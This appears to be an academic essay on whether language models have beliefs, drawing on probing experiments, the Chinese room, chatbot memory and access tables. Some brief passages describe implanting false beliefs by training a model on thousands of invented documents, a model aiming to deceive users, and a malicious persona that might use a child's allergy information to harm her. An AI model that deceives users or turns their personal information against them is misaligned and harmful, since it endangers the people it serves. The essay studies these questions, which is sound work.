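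Coherence requires the decoded answers to be consistent and not to depend on the wording. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should receive the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the decoding works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also work for the two joined by "and". We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but a coherent state would not mark both "even" and "odd" as true. Coherence alone is a weak test, because a state that tracked what was true in some imaginary world could pass it.

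Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. It excludes a model that marks truths about cities in one way and truths about plants in another. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this condition is pragmatic. Such a model would still track the truth in some sense, but we would have trouble finding out what it believed about a new subject. This matters for the availability criterion because something hard for us to decode might still be available to the system, for example if its later layers could read all the different ways it marks truth.

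To count as used, a state must help determine the output in a way appropriate to belief. It is not enough that researchers can decode information from it. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Use is easier to test with grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is". The effects of a belief also depend on the model's goals. True beliefs would help both a model trying to inform us and one trying to deceive us, but the two would say different things.

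None of these conditions requires concepts. Coherence comes closest to requiring them, but a system might store each simple proposition as a block without parts and still handle "not" and "and" correctly. Such a system would resemble the mind that draws all its conclusions from blocks and conditionals. So a state that met all four conditions might have much of the role of a belief without containing a concept the system could reuse.

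Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false sentences can differ between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Friedman and Duede report that Bürger and colleagues later identified two directions, one that generalises to new topics and one that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. This finding is more favourable to uniformity, although it is still unclear how much models use either direction. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adopts the conditions as connected standards but notes that coherence concerns a single moment. A model that reverses its answer when a user challenges it could be coherent both before and after.

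Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), who cite Herrmann and Levinstein's work among their inspirations, tested this question in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* They trained the language model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, for instance that cakes are normally baked at 450°F. They then checked whether the model applied the claim in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it gave the claim up under pressure. Models trained in this way usually applied and defended such claims, unless the claims were blatantly false. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems. However, it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the claim was apparently not available to the model for that task.

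### An experiment on flight recommendations

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that decodable information may go unused. The paper studies two versions of the language model Gemma-2 9B on a task in which the model recommends one of three flights to a user in each of five rounds. After each round the model sees which flight the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

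One version, the Bayes-trained model, had learned from the recommendations of an ideal reasoner that follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The other, the choice-trained model, had learned from the users' actual choices. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal reasoner's recommendations 84 per cent of the time, and the choice-trained model 69 per cent. Probes could recover estimates of the user's preferences from both, though less accurately from the choice-trained model.

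To test whether the models used these estimates, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 examples with a strong preference of one kind, such as a strong preference about price. They mixed this average, v, into the model's activations on a new case:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αv, with α = 0.5

They did this at 33 positions in the text and across eight layers. If the model used the estimate, its recommendation should have changed exactly when the injected preference would change the ideal reasoner's. The score gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same, so a model that ignored the injection would score about 0.5.

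The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the choice-trained model 0.52. A random vector of the same size barely affected the answers. Putting the Bayes-trained model's estimates into the choice-trained model raised its score to 0.61, so better estimates made up only part of the difference. Calculating the best flight directly from the estimates decoded from each model improved accuracy by 9 percentage points for the choice-trained model and 2 for the Bayes-trained one. The choice-trained model therefore seems to carry information about the user that it does not fully use.

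The score of 0.52 is weaker evidence than the score of 0.77, because an intervention can fail for other reasons. Changing one position in one layer had no effect, which suggests that the information is spread out and easy to miss. In the upper layers of the Bayes-trained model, the estimate could still be decoded but changing it no longer had any effect, perhaps because the model had already used the information.

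Even the positive result is far from establishing belief in the demanding sense. An estimate of the user's preferences affects which flight the model recommends, but the model may not be able to use the same estimate to write her a letter or predict which hotel she would like. The estimate's effects might be as narrow as those of the sepsis signal.

### Active concepts and believed propositions

Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes to propositions. A feature that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge constantly. These causes and effects are good evidence that the feature represents the bridge, but they do not show what, if anything, the model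 believes about it.

Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. The log for a chess program might include the goal of winning, a judgement with confidence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts such as QUEEN and WIN would not show whether the system judges that the move will win or wants it to win.

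Some experiments seem to change something like a believed proposition. Researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and the edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. Yet the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit affected more than one sentence, but its effect depended on whether the prompt mentioned the tower or the city first. Someone who believed that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could normally use that belief whichever was mentioned first.

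Such a state might still count as one of Chalmers's generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. They also include states whose contents are not structured like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings. He thinks "belief" may stand for several related notions, so disputes about which one is really belief are partly verbal. On this approach, we could say that the hospital assistant models the patient as septic, and predict from this that it will order tests, without settling whether it meets the availability criterion.

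In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Tsvetkov doubts that the experiments show networks representing propositions at all. A network might have the concepts THREE, TWO and GREATER THAN active at once without representing that three is greater than two rather than the reverse. She argues that a probe can assemble a proposition from separate pieces of information, in which case the probe, not the network, has combined them. Interventions do not settle the matter, because changing one concept could alter the output through a learned association with another, even if the network never combines the two into a proposition. The Othello network, for example, might rely on many rules of thumb about moves and squares.

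The best evidence for joined concepts comes from Feng and colleagues. When a model reads that Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos, it seems to add a shared tag to the activations for each pair:

Bob + tag 1, Peru + tag 1; Alice + tag 2, Laos + tag 2

A probe that reads the tags can recover who lives where. Tsvetkov calls this associative binding and compares it to putting the same folder label on two files, which does not merge their contents. She thinks a proposition requires structural binding, in which the concepts become parts of a single representation.

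Her demand for a single representation may be too strong. If the model itself uses the tags to answer questions about where Bob lives, the tags at least help to join the concepts. Researchers could test this by swapping the tags on Peru and Laos and checking whether the model then answers that Bob lives in Laos. But Tsvetkov also points out that the tagged activations include nothing for the relation, LIVES IN. If the tags were the same for "Bob lives in Peru" and "Bob is afraid of Peru", they could not be the model's whole representation of either proposition.

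She does not think generalised attitudes avoid the problem either. Until Chalmers says exactly what is required to have such an attitude, we cannot check whether a network has one. If the conditions differ too much from those for ordinary belief, the attitudes lose the familiar explanatory value that made them attractive. If the conditions are too similar, researchers will again have to find concepts joined into propositions.

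### Whether behaviour comes first

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should not start by looking for beliefs inside a model. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A person accepts something when they treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not they believe it. A doctor who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of sepsis may accept that the patient has it when deciding whether to give antibiotics, because waiting would be dangerous. She would not accept it when recording the cause of death.

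A state of acceptance could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, since it influences what a system does, can occur across subjects and has to be fairly consistent. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should change with the evidence, so we have to vary the situation to tell them apart. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour across many contexts. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying a single feather, and propose varying the prompts, the earlier conversation and the tools available to the model.

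Representationalists reply that behaviour is a poor guide to language models and that we have unusually good access to their internals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that we can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering her bets, but a model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about them. We can, however, read and change every activation in the model. The experiment on flights supports the representationalists on one point, since a bad recommendation may come from a bad estimate of the user's preferences or from failing to use a good one, and we cannot tell which from the recommendation alone.

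The claim that models provide little behaviour to study has weakened since 2024, because models now search the web, write and run code and send emails. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* also found considerable order in their behaviour. For the most capable models, a single latent state was enough to reconstruct behaviour across 16 different prompts with an AUC above 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tasks included screening for kidney disease and playing the deception game Werewolf. This suggests that behaviour can give researchers a fairly stable target to look for inside the model, but it does not show which activations are responsible.

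Friedman and Duede seem to be right that a probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance, but that does not mean the answer lies outside the model. A model's behavior under different stakes depends on its mechanism and its inputs, so someone who fully understood the mechanism could predict it. Nobody understands a large model that well, so for now researchers need to combine the two kinds of test. In the hospital, they could raise the sepsis signal by hand and see what the assistant does when blood tests are cheap, when they are scarce, and when a nurse only wants to know what is wrong with the patient. As the assistant is wired, the rule would trigger an order for the tests every time, and the nurse would get the same answer as before.

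## Which system has the belief

Researchers must decide what counts as the hospital assistant before they can find out how it behaves when the stakes change. The criterion requires the concepts in p to be available to S as a whole, but it doesn't specify which system S is. If we treated a speaker's language mechanism as the whole, for instance, even the rule of grammar that she stores without believing it would pass. If we could draw the boundary around whatever uses a state, almost any state would pass and the test would be trivial. We therefore need some other way to pick out the candidate believer before we ask what is available to it.

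### Persons and their parts

Dennett's distinction between the personal and the subpersonal helps us identify the believer when we are dealing with human beings. He drew it in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using the example of pain. A woman touches a hot stove and pulls her hand away. If we ask her why, she says that it hurt. If we ask how she knew that it hurt, she has little to add. Dennett thought that explanations in terms of a person's sensations, beliefs and wants end quickly in this way. A physiologist can continue much longer, but she will talk about nerve endings, impulses and muscles, and no nerve in her account feels pain. Dennett called the woman's explanation personal and the physiologist's subpersonal.

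On this approach, the whole system is whatever we explain by citing beliefs and wants, which need not be the largest system around. A driver and her car form a larger system, but the belief that the light is red is the driver's. A belief has to be available to the processes by which the believer reasons, speaks and decides what to do, but it doesn't have to reach every part of the believer, such as the driver's liver.

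A person normally has one body, one voice and one continuous memory, so it rarely matters which of these we use to identify her. In a machine, they can identify different systems, and a well-known thought experiment describes a human being for whom the same is true.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself alone in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. He passes back the characters the rules prescribe, and his answers are as good as a Chinese reader's. Suppose the story is about a customer who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant. If someone asks whether the customer ate the hamburger, the room returns the characters for "no", even though Searle does not know that anyone mentioned a hamburger.

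Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he would be running the program without understanding anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains the "systems reply", which holds that he considered the wrong agent. Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the slips of paper, and according to the reply, the whole system understands the story. Similarly, the system might believe that the customer left the hamburger uneaten even though Searle does not.

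Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he would still not understand Chinese. He concluded that the system would not understand it either.

That conclusion follows only if a man must understand whatever any part of him understands. Searle's opponents can deny this and say that the man's body now houses two systems, one that converses in English and one that converses in Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists a "virtual mind reply", on which running the program might create a mind distinct from the man who runs it. The availability criterion gives these opponents some support. The man can use the concept HAMBURGER in English, but he cannot apply it to the Chinese story. If someone warned him in Chinese that the building was on fire, he would write a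 suitable reply but would not leave. The criterion therefore implies that the man does not believe what is written in Chinese, but it allows that some other system might.

Searle anticipated the idea of two systems and objected that they are not remotely alike. The English one knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one only matches shapes. He added that if a program connecting inputs to outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would have to understand things too. This is a good objection to anyone who counts every part that processes information as a believer, but the criterion doesn't do that, and a stomach has nothing like a reusable concept. The dispute is over whether the Chinese system only matches shapes. The man's failure to understand Chinese cannot settle this, because he would not understand it either way. But Searle's opponents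 have not shown that a second believer exists, only that the man's ignorance does not rule one out.

### Parts that disagree with the whole

Rosa's network raises the same question about parts and wholes. The network is 85 per cent confident that p, and it belongs to a larger system that treats as true anything the network is more than 80 per cent confident of. Is the larger system uncertain whether p?

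For Rosa, a state counts as uncertainty only if it has the effects that uncertainty typically has, such as hesitation over decisions that depend on p. The network cannot produce these effects alone, because the 0.85 is its final output. So a larger system has to use the number in a way that is appropriate to uncertainty in particular. A training algorithm that compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights does not qualify, because it does this with every output, confident or not. The rule in Rosa's example does not qualify either, because it makes the system reason and act without hesitation, as though p were certain.

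One solution, denial, is that the 0.85 is not a state of uncertainty, because it does not play that role in the larger system. The other, inheritance, is that the 0.85 is a state of uncertainty that belongs to the larger system, which ignores it. Inheritance has some initial appeal because we would like to criticise the system for disregarding its own uncertainty, and denial implies that it has none.

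Rosa raises two problems for inheritance. Suppose a system contains two networks that predict the weather. One is 85 per cent confident of rain, the other is certain, and the system gives priority to the second. It seems wrong to say that this system is uncertain about the rain but ignores its uncertainty. Defenders of inheritance need to explain why a system takes on the uncertainty of its part in the original case but not in this one.

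The other problem involves a single network whose output unit receives a total input that registers the probability of rain. The unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 0.6, and 0 otherwise. We would normally call this network overconfident, rather than say that it is uncertain and ignoring its uncertainty. But like the larger system, it uses a threshold to turn an intermediate probability into a yes-or-no answer, so it is unclear why we should say that the larger system is ignoring its own uncertainty but the network isn't.

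Rosa prefers denial because it is simpler. It treats both cases alike, since neither system hesitates and so neither is uncertain. Earlier in the paper he mentions a third option, that the network is uncertain and the larger system is not, but he does not assess it when he compares the other two. This would be a level split in the strict sense. His two problems do not affect it, because they concern what a whole inherits from its parts, but his own requirement about effects counts against it. If the network does nothing with the 0.85, it is hardly a better candidate for uncertainty than the larger system.

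There is also a better argument for denial than its simplicity. Suppose the network is 85 per cent confident of p and 85 per cent confident of q, and the two are independent. The probability that both are true is then

0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72,

which is below the threshold. But the rule has already let p and q through separately, so the system can infer "p and q" and treat that as true as well. Once a proposition is over the line, the number behind it makes no further difference, and 0.99 would have led to the same inferences.

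A doctor who is 85 per cent sure of a diagnosis may act on it, but her doubt would show if the treatment were more dangerous or if someone offered her a cheap extra test. If the machine kept its probability estimate and ordered further tests whenever a mistake would be harmful, we would have good reason to call the whole machine uncertain, even when it acted without hesitation. So it seems right to deny that a system is uncertain if it discards the estimate, but wrong if it keeps the estimate for other uses. Engineers can still criticise the design of a system that discards information it needs, without claiming that the system is uncertain.

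Rosa writes about uncertainty and does not apply the argument to concepts, but much of it carries over. Suppose a program for sorting photographs contains two networks. One sorts by shape and groups whales with fish, and the other groups them with mammals. The program always follows the second network when they disagree. If a whole inherited every concept of its parts, this program would have a concept of fish that included whales, although nothing it does as a whole relies on that concept. People would likewise have the concept of binocular disparity, because their visual systems register it. The counterpart of denial avoids these results because it implies that what a part represents gives the whole a concept only if the whole can use that representation.

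However, concepts differ from uncertainty in that people can have them for years without using them. Someone who would not hesitate about p under any circumstances is not uncertain about it, but a woman who played chess as a child still has the concept CASTLING even if she has not thought about the game since. To show that a concept is confined to one part of a machine, researchers would therefore have to show that the rest of the machine cannot use it, not merely that it hasn't. This is harder if access varies with the task.

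### Who is the believer in a language model?

Rosa stipulates what the larger system is. With a deployed language model, several systems are candidates, and they can differ in what they believe. Suppose that on Monday Ana tells a chatbot that her daughter Mia is allergic to peanuts. Later in the same conversation, the chatbot suggests a birthday cake without nuts and mentions the allergy. The service also saves the note "Mia is allergic to peanuts" in a file, which its software adds to Ana's future conversations. On Thursday Ana starts a new conversation and asks for ideas for Mia's packed lunch.

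In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the notion of "quasi-beliefs" for such cases. Roughly, a system quasi-believes that p if interpreting it as believing that p makes sense of its behaviour. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) emphasises, this leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. We can therefore ask which candidate quasi-believes that Mia is allergic to peanuts before deciding whether any of them really believes it.

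One candidate is the model itself, meaning the weights together with the design of the network. The weights contain nothing about Mia, so if another user asks about Ana's daughter, the model cannot tell him anything. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons Chalmers gives for rejecting this candidate: a model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single character fits it. These reasons are strongest for beliefs about particular users. The weights are a much better candidate for believing that peanuts cause allergic reactions, because every conversation can draw on that information.

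Another candidate is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the processing happens. A particular computer would be a poor choice, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Monday's instance uses the information about the allergy to plan the cake, and it could also use it to choose a restaurant or write to Mia's school. Thursday's is a different instance, which gets the information by reading the note.

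Some services switch models partway through a conversation. Chalmers therefore prefers to identify the believer with a thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which office workers undergo a procedure that separates their memories of work from their memories of home. Each worker has one body and arguably two minds, like the man who has memorised Searle's rulebook.

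Beckmann and Butlin think that a change of model brings a new mind. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text and uses them in later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the step at the 101st piece of text has 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 in each of 80 layers for each of 100 positions). The stored results can include things not in the text. When researchers asked Claude for a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the model began writing the line. A different model cannot use these results and has to compute its own from the written conversation, so it might choose another rhyme.

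Beckmann and Butlin use the same facts to answer Jonathan Birch, who argues that the steps of a conversation are too loosely connected for there to be any lasting subject. Suppose the service switches models after Ana mentions the allergy. If Beckmann and Butlin are right about changes of model, a second believer forms the belief from the same words, whereas if Chalmers is right, one believer keeps it. Ana gets a cake without nuts either way. The difference would matter more if the old model had worked something out about Mia and not yet written it down, because the new model might never reach the same conclusion.

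Another candidate is the character that the model presents. Suppose Ana asks the chatbot to play a pirate who thinks allergies are nonsense. The pirate says that peanuts never hurt anyone, but when the game ends, the chatbot reminds Ana to keep them away from Mia. The pirate is a shallow role, and it would be odd to conclude that the chatbot had changed its mind twice. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish such roles from "personas", such as the helpful assistant, which are stable sets of dispositions that recur across conversations. They cite evidence that a model playing a historical figure mostly keeps its internal marking of claims as true or false, whereas training that makes a model broadly malicious changes this marking more deeply.

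They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led it to present itself as conscious. They changed the stored results for the model's own earlier replies by about 15 per cent in one direction, then asked ten times who it was. All ten times, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the altered one called itself a "language model". This suggests that the model reconstructs its persona partly from stored states, not only from the words of the conversation.

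Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that each persona within a conversation is a separate mind. They admit that this view has a drawback, since a new persona would begin with access to everything the previous one had learned. If a malicious persona replaced the assistant after Ana mentioned the allergy, it could still use that information, perhaps to harm Mia. For beliefs of this kind, it seems simpler to say that one instance kept its belief and changed its values. Asking the model which candidate it is would not help, because researchers can train models to identify with their weights, with an instance or with an agent, as *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes.

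The last candidate is an agent that includes the model, its memory files and its tools. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Software records each agent's observations as sentences in a "memory stream", selects the relevant ones and passes them to a language model, which plans the agent's day. One agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes that p when its memory stream contains a sentence with the content p. By that standard, the agent in Ana's case believes that Mia is allergic to peanuts even on Tuesday, when no conversation is running, much as people keep their beliefs while asleep.

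The candidates compare as follows on whether they quasi-believe that Mia is allergic to peanuts:

| Candidate | Monday, after Ana mentions it | Tuesday, no conversation | Thursday, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | No | No | No |
| One virtual instance | Yes | None is running | Yes, a new one |
| The pirate | No | Not being played | Not being played |
| The agent with memory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

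These verdicts are about different systems, so they do not conflict. Which system we should consider depends on what we want to explain. Monday's instance is enough to explain the cake. We also need the file to explain why the chatbot avoids peanuts on Thursday, although Ana has not mentioned them that day. It would be a mistake to use evidence about one system to attribute the belief to another, for example by concluding from the conversation about the cake that the model behind every user's chatbot has a belief about Mia.

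### Whether a database is part of the system

If the agent includes a file of notes, it might also include a large database or even the web. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes between information in a model's weights, in the text it is processing, and in external storage. A system that can look something up in external storage does not obviously believe it already.

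Andy Clark and David Chalmers considered a similar question about people in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes things down in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They point to four features of the case:

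1. Otto uses the notebook constantly and rarely acts without it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were unsure whether belief requires past acceptance, since people might acquire beliefs by subliminal perception or by someone's tampering with their memory.

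The file about Ana has at least the first three features. The software adds it to each of her conversations, and the model can read it directly and normally takes it to be true. The chatbot also wrote the note because of what Ana told it, although it is doubtful whether this involved conscious acceptance. The web is a much weaker candidate, at least if the chatbot searches it only occasionally and checks what it finds.

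Critics object that conditions like these count too much as belief. Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that, without the requirement of past acceptance, anyone with a telephone and access to directory enquiries would believe the number of every person listed. The objection is at least as troubling for machines. A pharmacy's chatbot might consult a database of 100,000 drug interactions before every answer and accept whatever it finds. Without the requirement, the chatbot would believe all 100,000 entries, including those nobody has ever asked about. Adding the requirement would rule out all of these beliefs, but it would also make it hard to see how the chatbot could believe anything stored in its weights, since training put that information there without anything much like conscious acceptance.

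The availability criterion is another way to limit what counts. A database entry, like a sentence in Otto's notebook, is a string of characters. Its concepts have no effect until someone or something reads it, so we should ask how readily the system can combine the entry with its other information. Suppose Ana's file grows too long to add to every conversation, so the software selects only the notes that most resemble her question. One note says that Mia is allergic to peanuts, and another says that she eats at her friend Leo's house on Fridays. Ana asks what she should tell Leo's mother. The software might find the note about Fridays but miss the one about the allergy, and the chatbot would then fail to warn Ana about it.

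People forget things too, so one such failure would not show that the agent never had the belief about the allergy. But if the agent could use the note only when a question happened to resemble it, there would be less reason to call the note a belief than when the software added the whole file. The pharmacy's database raises the same issue on a larger scale. If the chatbot can only look up one pair of drugs at a time, it can use each entry for only one kind of question. There would be more reason to say it believes the entries if it could also combine them, for instance to work out that a patient's three medicines all become dangerous with grapefruit juice and that she should change her breakfast.

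## Availability as free use in reasoning and action

On the functional reading of the criterion, a concept is available to a system to the degree that the system can use it across tasks, combine it with its other concepts and act on the results. If a pharmacy's chatbot can look up only one pair of drugs at a time, for example, that limit makes a concept less available to it. How engineers built the system and whether it is conscious do not matter. The reading draws on Stich's idea that beliefs can combine with almost any other belief, and on Evans's idea that they serve many projects. It does not specify how much use is enough to attribute a belief.

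### Combining concepts

Evans turned the idea of free combination into a condition on thinking. He pointed out in 1982 that the thought that John is happy has something in common with the thought that Harry is happy, and something else in common with the thought that John is sad. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, quotes his description of a thought as lying where two series of thoughts cross, one about the same thing and one about the same property. The generality constraint follows from this picture. Let T(p) mean that S can think that p. Then, for any things a and b and any properties F and G of which S has concepts,

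if T(a is F) and T(b is G), then T(a is G) and T(b is F).

Suppose a ward's computer stores patients and conditions separately and can pair any patient with any condition. It passes because it can represent that the patient in bed 12 has sepsis and the patient in bed 13 has a fever, and can also represent them with the conditions swapped. If the ward instead had only a sepsis detector wired to bed 12 and a fever detector wired to bed 13, this equipment would fail because it could not register sepsis in bed 13.

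The constraint applies to what S can think, whether or not S believes it. A nurse who believes that the patient in bed 12 has sepsis must be able to wonder whether the patient in bed 13 has it too, even if she is certain that the second patient does not.

A system with only one thought would literally satisfy the formula, because it has no other concepts to swap in. Queloz adapts Andy Clark's example of a robot that can do nothing except say "The cat is on the mat" when there is a cat on a mat in front of it. We would hardly conclude that the robot can think but has only one thought. Queloz quotes Wittgenstein's reason, that there would be no point in mentioning a name if it could occur in only one proposition. So we should add that S must be able to use each concept in several combinations. The sepsis signal, like the robot, has no parts to reuse.

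Philosophers disagree about how far the constraint extends. According to Queloz, Elisabeth Camp defends an unrestricted version, Imogen Dickie defends a weaker one, and Charles Travis criticises the whole idea. On an unrestricted version, someone who can think that a patient has sepsis and that seven is a prime number can also think that seven has sepsis. This disagreement matters little for machines. A medical system that could not represent that the patient in bed 13 has sepsis would lack an ability we expect of anyone who has the concept, but being unable to represent that a number has sepsis would not make it a worse system.

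A standard objection to neural networks used to be that they could not combine concepts in this way. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were badly suited to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Queloz thinks networks have now met this challenge or come close, and cites a training method that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2023.

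But a system could combine its concepts freely and still do nothing with the results. Queloz imagines a detector that lights up red only in front of Fs. You could use it to sort Fs from non-Fs without knowing what follows from being an F. Fodor denied that having a concept requires grasping any such connections, while Robert Brandom and others hold that it does. On the functional reading, Brandom is right about the concepts in beliefs, because a belief that supported no conclusions and guided no actions would have none of the uses that distinguish beliefs from other states.

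In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take belief to require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They find the evidence for representations in language models quite strong. They are less sure about action, because it is unclear whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

### Access tables

The generality constraint concerns which thoughts a system can have. We also need a way to describe which information it can use, and when. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized phone books sorted by number instead of by name. These contained the same listings as ordinary phone books, but a hacker who had only a number could find the owner's name at once. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this example to argue that to explain what people do, we must say both what information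 they have and for which purposes they can access it.

Their main device is the access table, which pairs each situation in which someone has to choose or answer with the information immediately available to them in it. For example, when someone asks Jack how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he cannot remember. His table has her apartment in the row for questions that give a name, and nothing in the row for questions that give an apartment.

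A simplified table for the hospital assistant on the night in question looks like this:

| Task | Information the assistant can use |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to order blood tests for bed 12 | The patient probably has sepsis |
| Tell a nurse whether the patient in bed 12 has sepsis | Nothing about this patient's infection |
| Explain what sepsis is | General facts about sepsis |
| Advise on whether to postpone the patient's surgery | General facts about sepsis, but not that this patient may have it |

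An agent's table predicts what it will do, given what it wants, but does not describe how the agent works internally. Elga and Rayo stress that two rows need not correspond to two components, and that creatures built quite differently could have the same table. The tables therefore suit the functional reading.

They are also limited for our purposes because the entries are in our words. "Sepsis" occurs in several rows of the assistant's table, but this does not show that the assistant uses a single concept in all of them. If it did, it could combine the information in the first row with the general facts in the third and conclude that the patient in bed 12 needs antibiotics soon. It can't do this, because nothing connects the signal with the language model's information about the disease.

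Elga and Rayo prefer a rough rule, based on Eric Schwitzgebel's work, that we should ascribe a belief to an agent when its table predicts "a sufficient portion" of the dispositions that people associate with that belief. Ordering blood tests is only a small portion of what people expect from someone who believes that a patient has sepsis. Elga and Rayo find it tempting to say that an agent believes that p if the information that p occurs in at least one row of its table, but they reject this view. It would imply that the assistant believes that the patient probably has sepsis.

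The size of the portion depends on how we divide up the tasks. If ordering tests at one o'clock and ordering them at two o'clock counted as separate tasks, we could fill the table with successes without finding anything new. Elga and Rayo want situations divided finely enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarsely enough that the table remains a systematic description. By that standard, all the orders for tests belong in one row.

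### Whether people would pass

If belief required information to be available for every task, people would have very few beliefs. Jack presumably believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, even though he cannot say who lives there. Most people know how to spell "dreamt" but struggle to think of an English word ending in "mt". Elga and Rayo think that solving this puzzle makes information people already had accessible for a new purpose.

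Some people are more deeply divided. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, when working with a police artist, just as confidently produces a sketch of a fat man without a beard. If we said she believes the culprit had a beard, we would predict the wrong sketch, and if we said she was unsure, we would wrongly predict hesitation. It is correct to call her confused, but an access table also distinguishes her from a second confused witness, who picks beardless men and produces sketches of bearded ones.

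This is a good objection to requiring full integration, but a weaker one to the criterion itself. The witness uses the concept BEARD both at the line-up and with the artist, and she could use it for many other purposes, but her information about the culprit varies. Jack likewise has no trouble with the concepts of a neighbour or an apartment. So the criterion can require the concepts in a belief to be widely available while allowing the belief itself to be missing from some rows.

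We also don't credit people with a belief just because the information guides one of their actions. A patient known as D.F. could not describe or demonstrate the angle of a slot, but she turned a card correctly when she reached out to post it through. Information about the angle was available for posting the card and apparently for little else. It would be strange to say that she believed the slot was diagonal, although she could presumably think about diagonal things. A person can therefore have all the concepts in a proposition, and use the information in one kind of action, without believing the proposition.

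A mind can also have limited access to its information without being divided into separate compartments. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who fails to realise that her move leads to an easy checkmate. He describes this as a problem of access rather than ignorance, but thinks it is a crude simplification to say that the information sits in different fragments. The player sees all the pieces and knows how they move, but she has not worked out what follows.

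### Recall in one direction

Language models have had a problem much like Jack's. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts, and always after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The researchers then asked the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

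The largest model, when given a description and asked for the name, answered correctly 96.7 per cent of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, and never if they had put the name first. In the latter case, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models and additional wordings did not help.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parents and children. When asked about the same pairs in the other direction, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is less conclusive than the one for GPT-3, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order occurred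 in GPT-4's training data, and its later training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private individuals.

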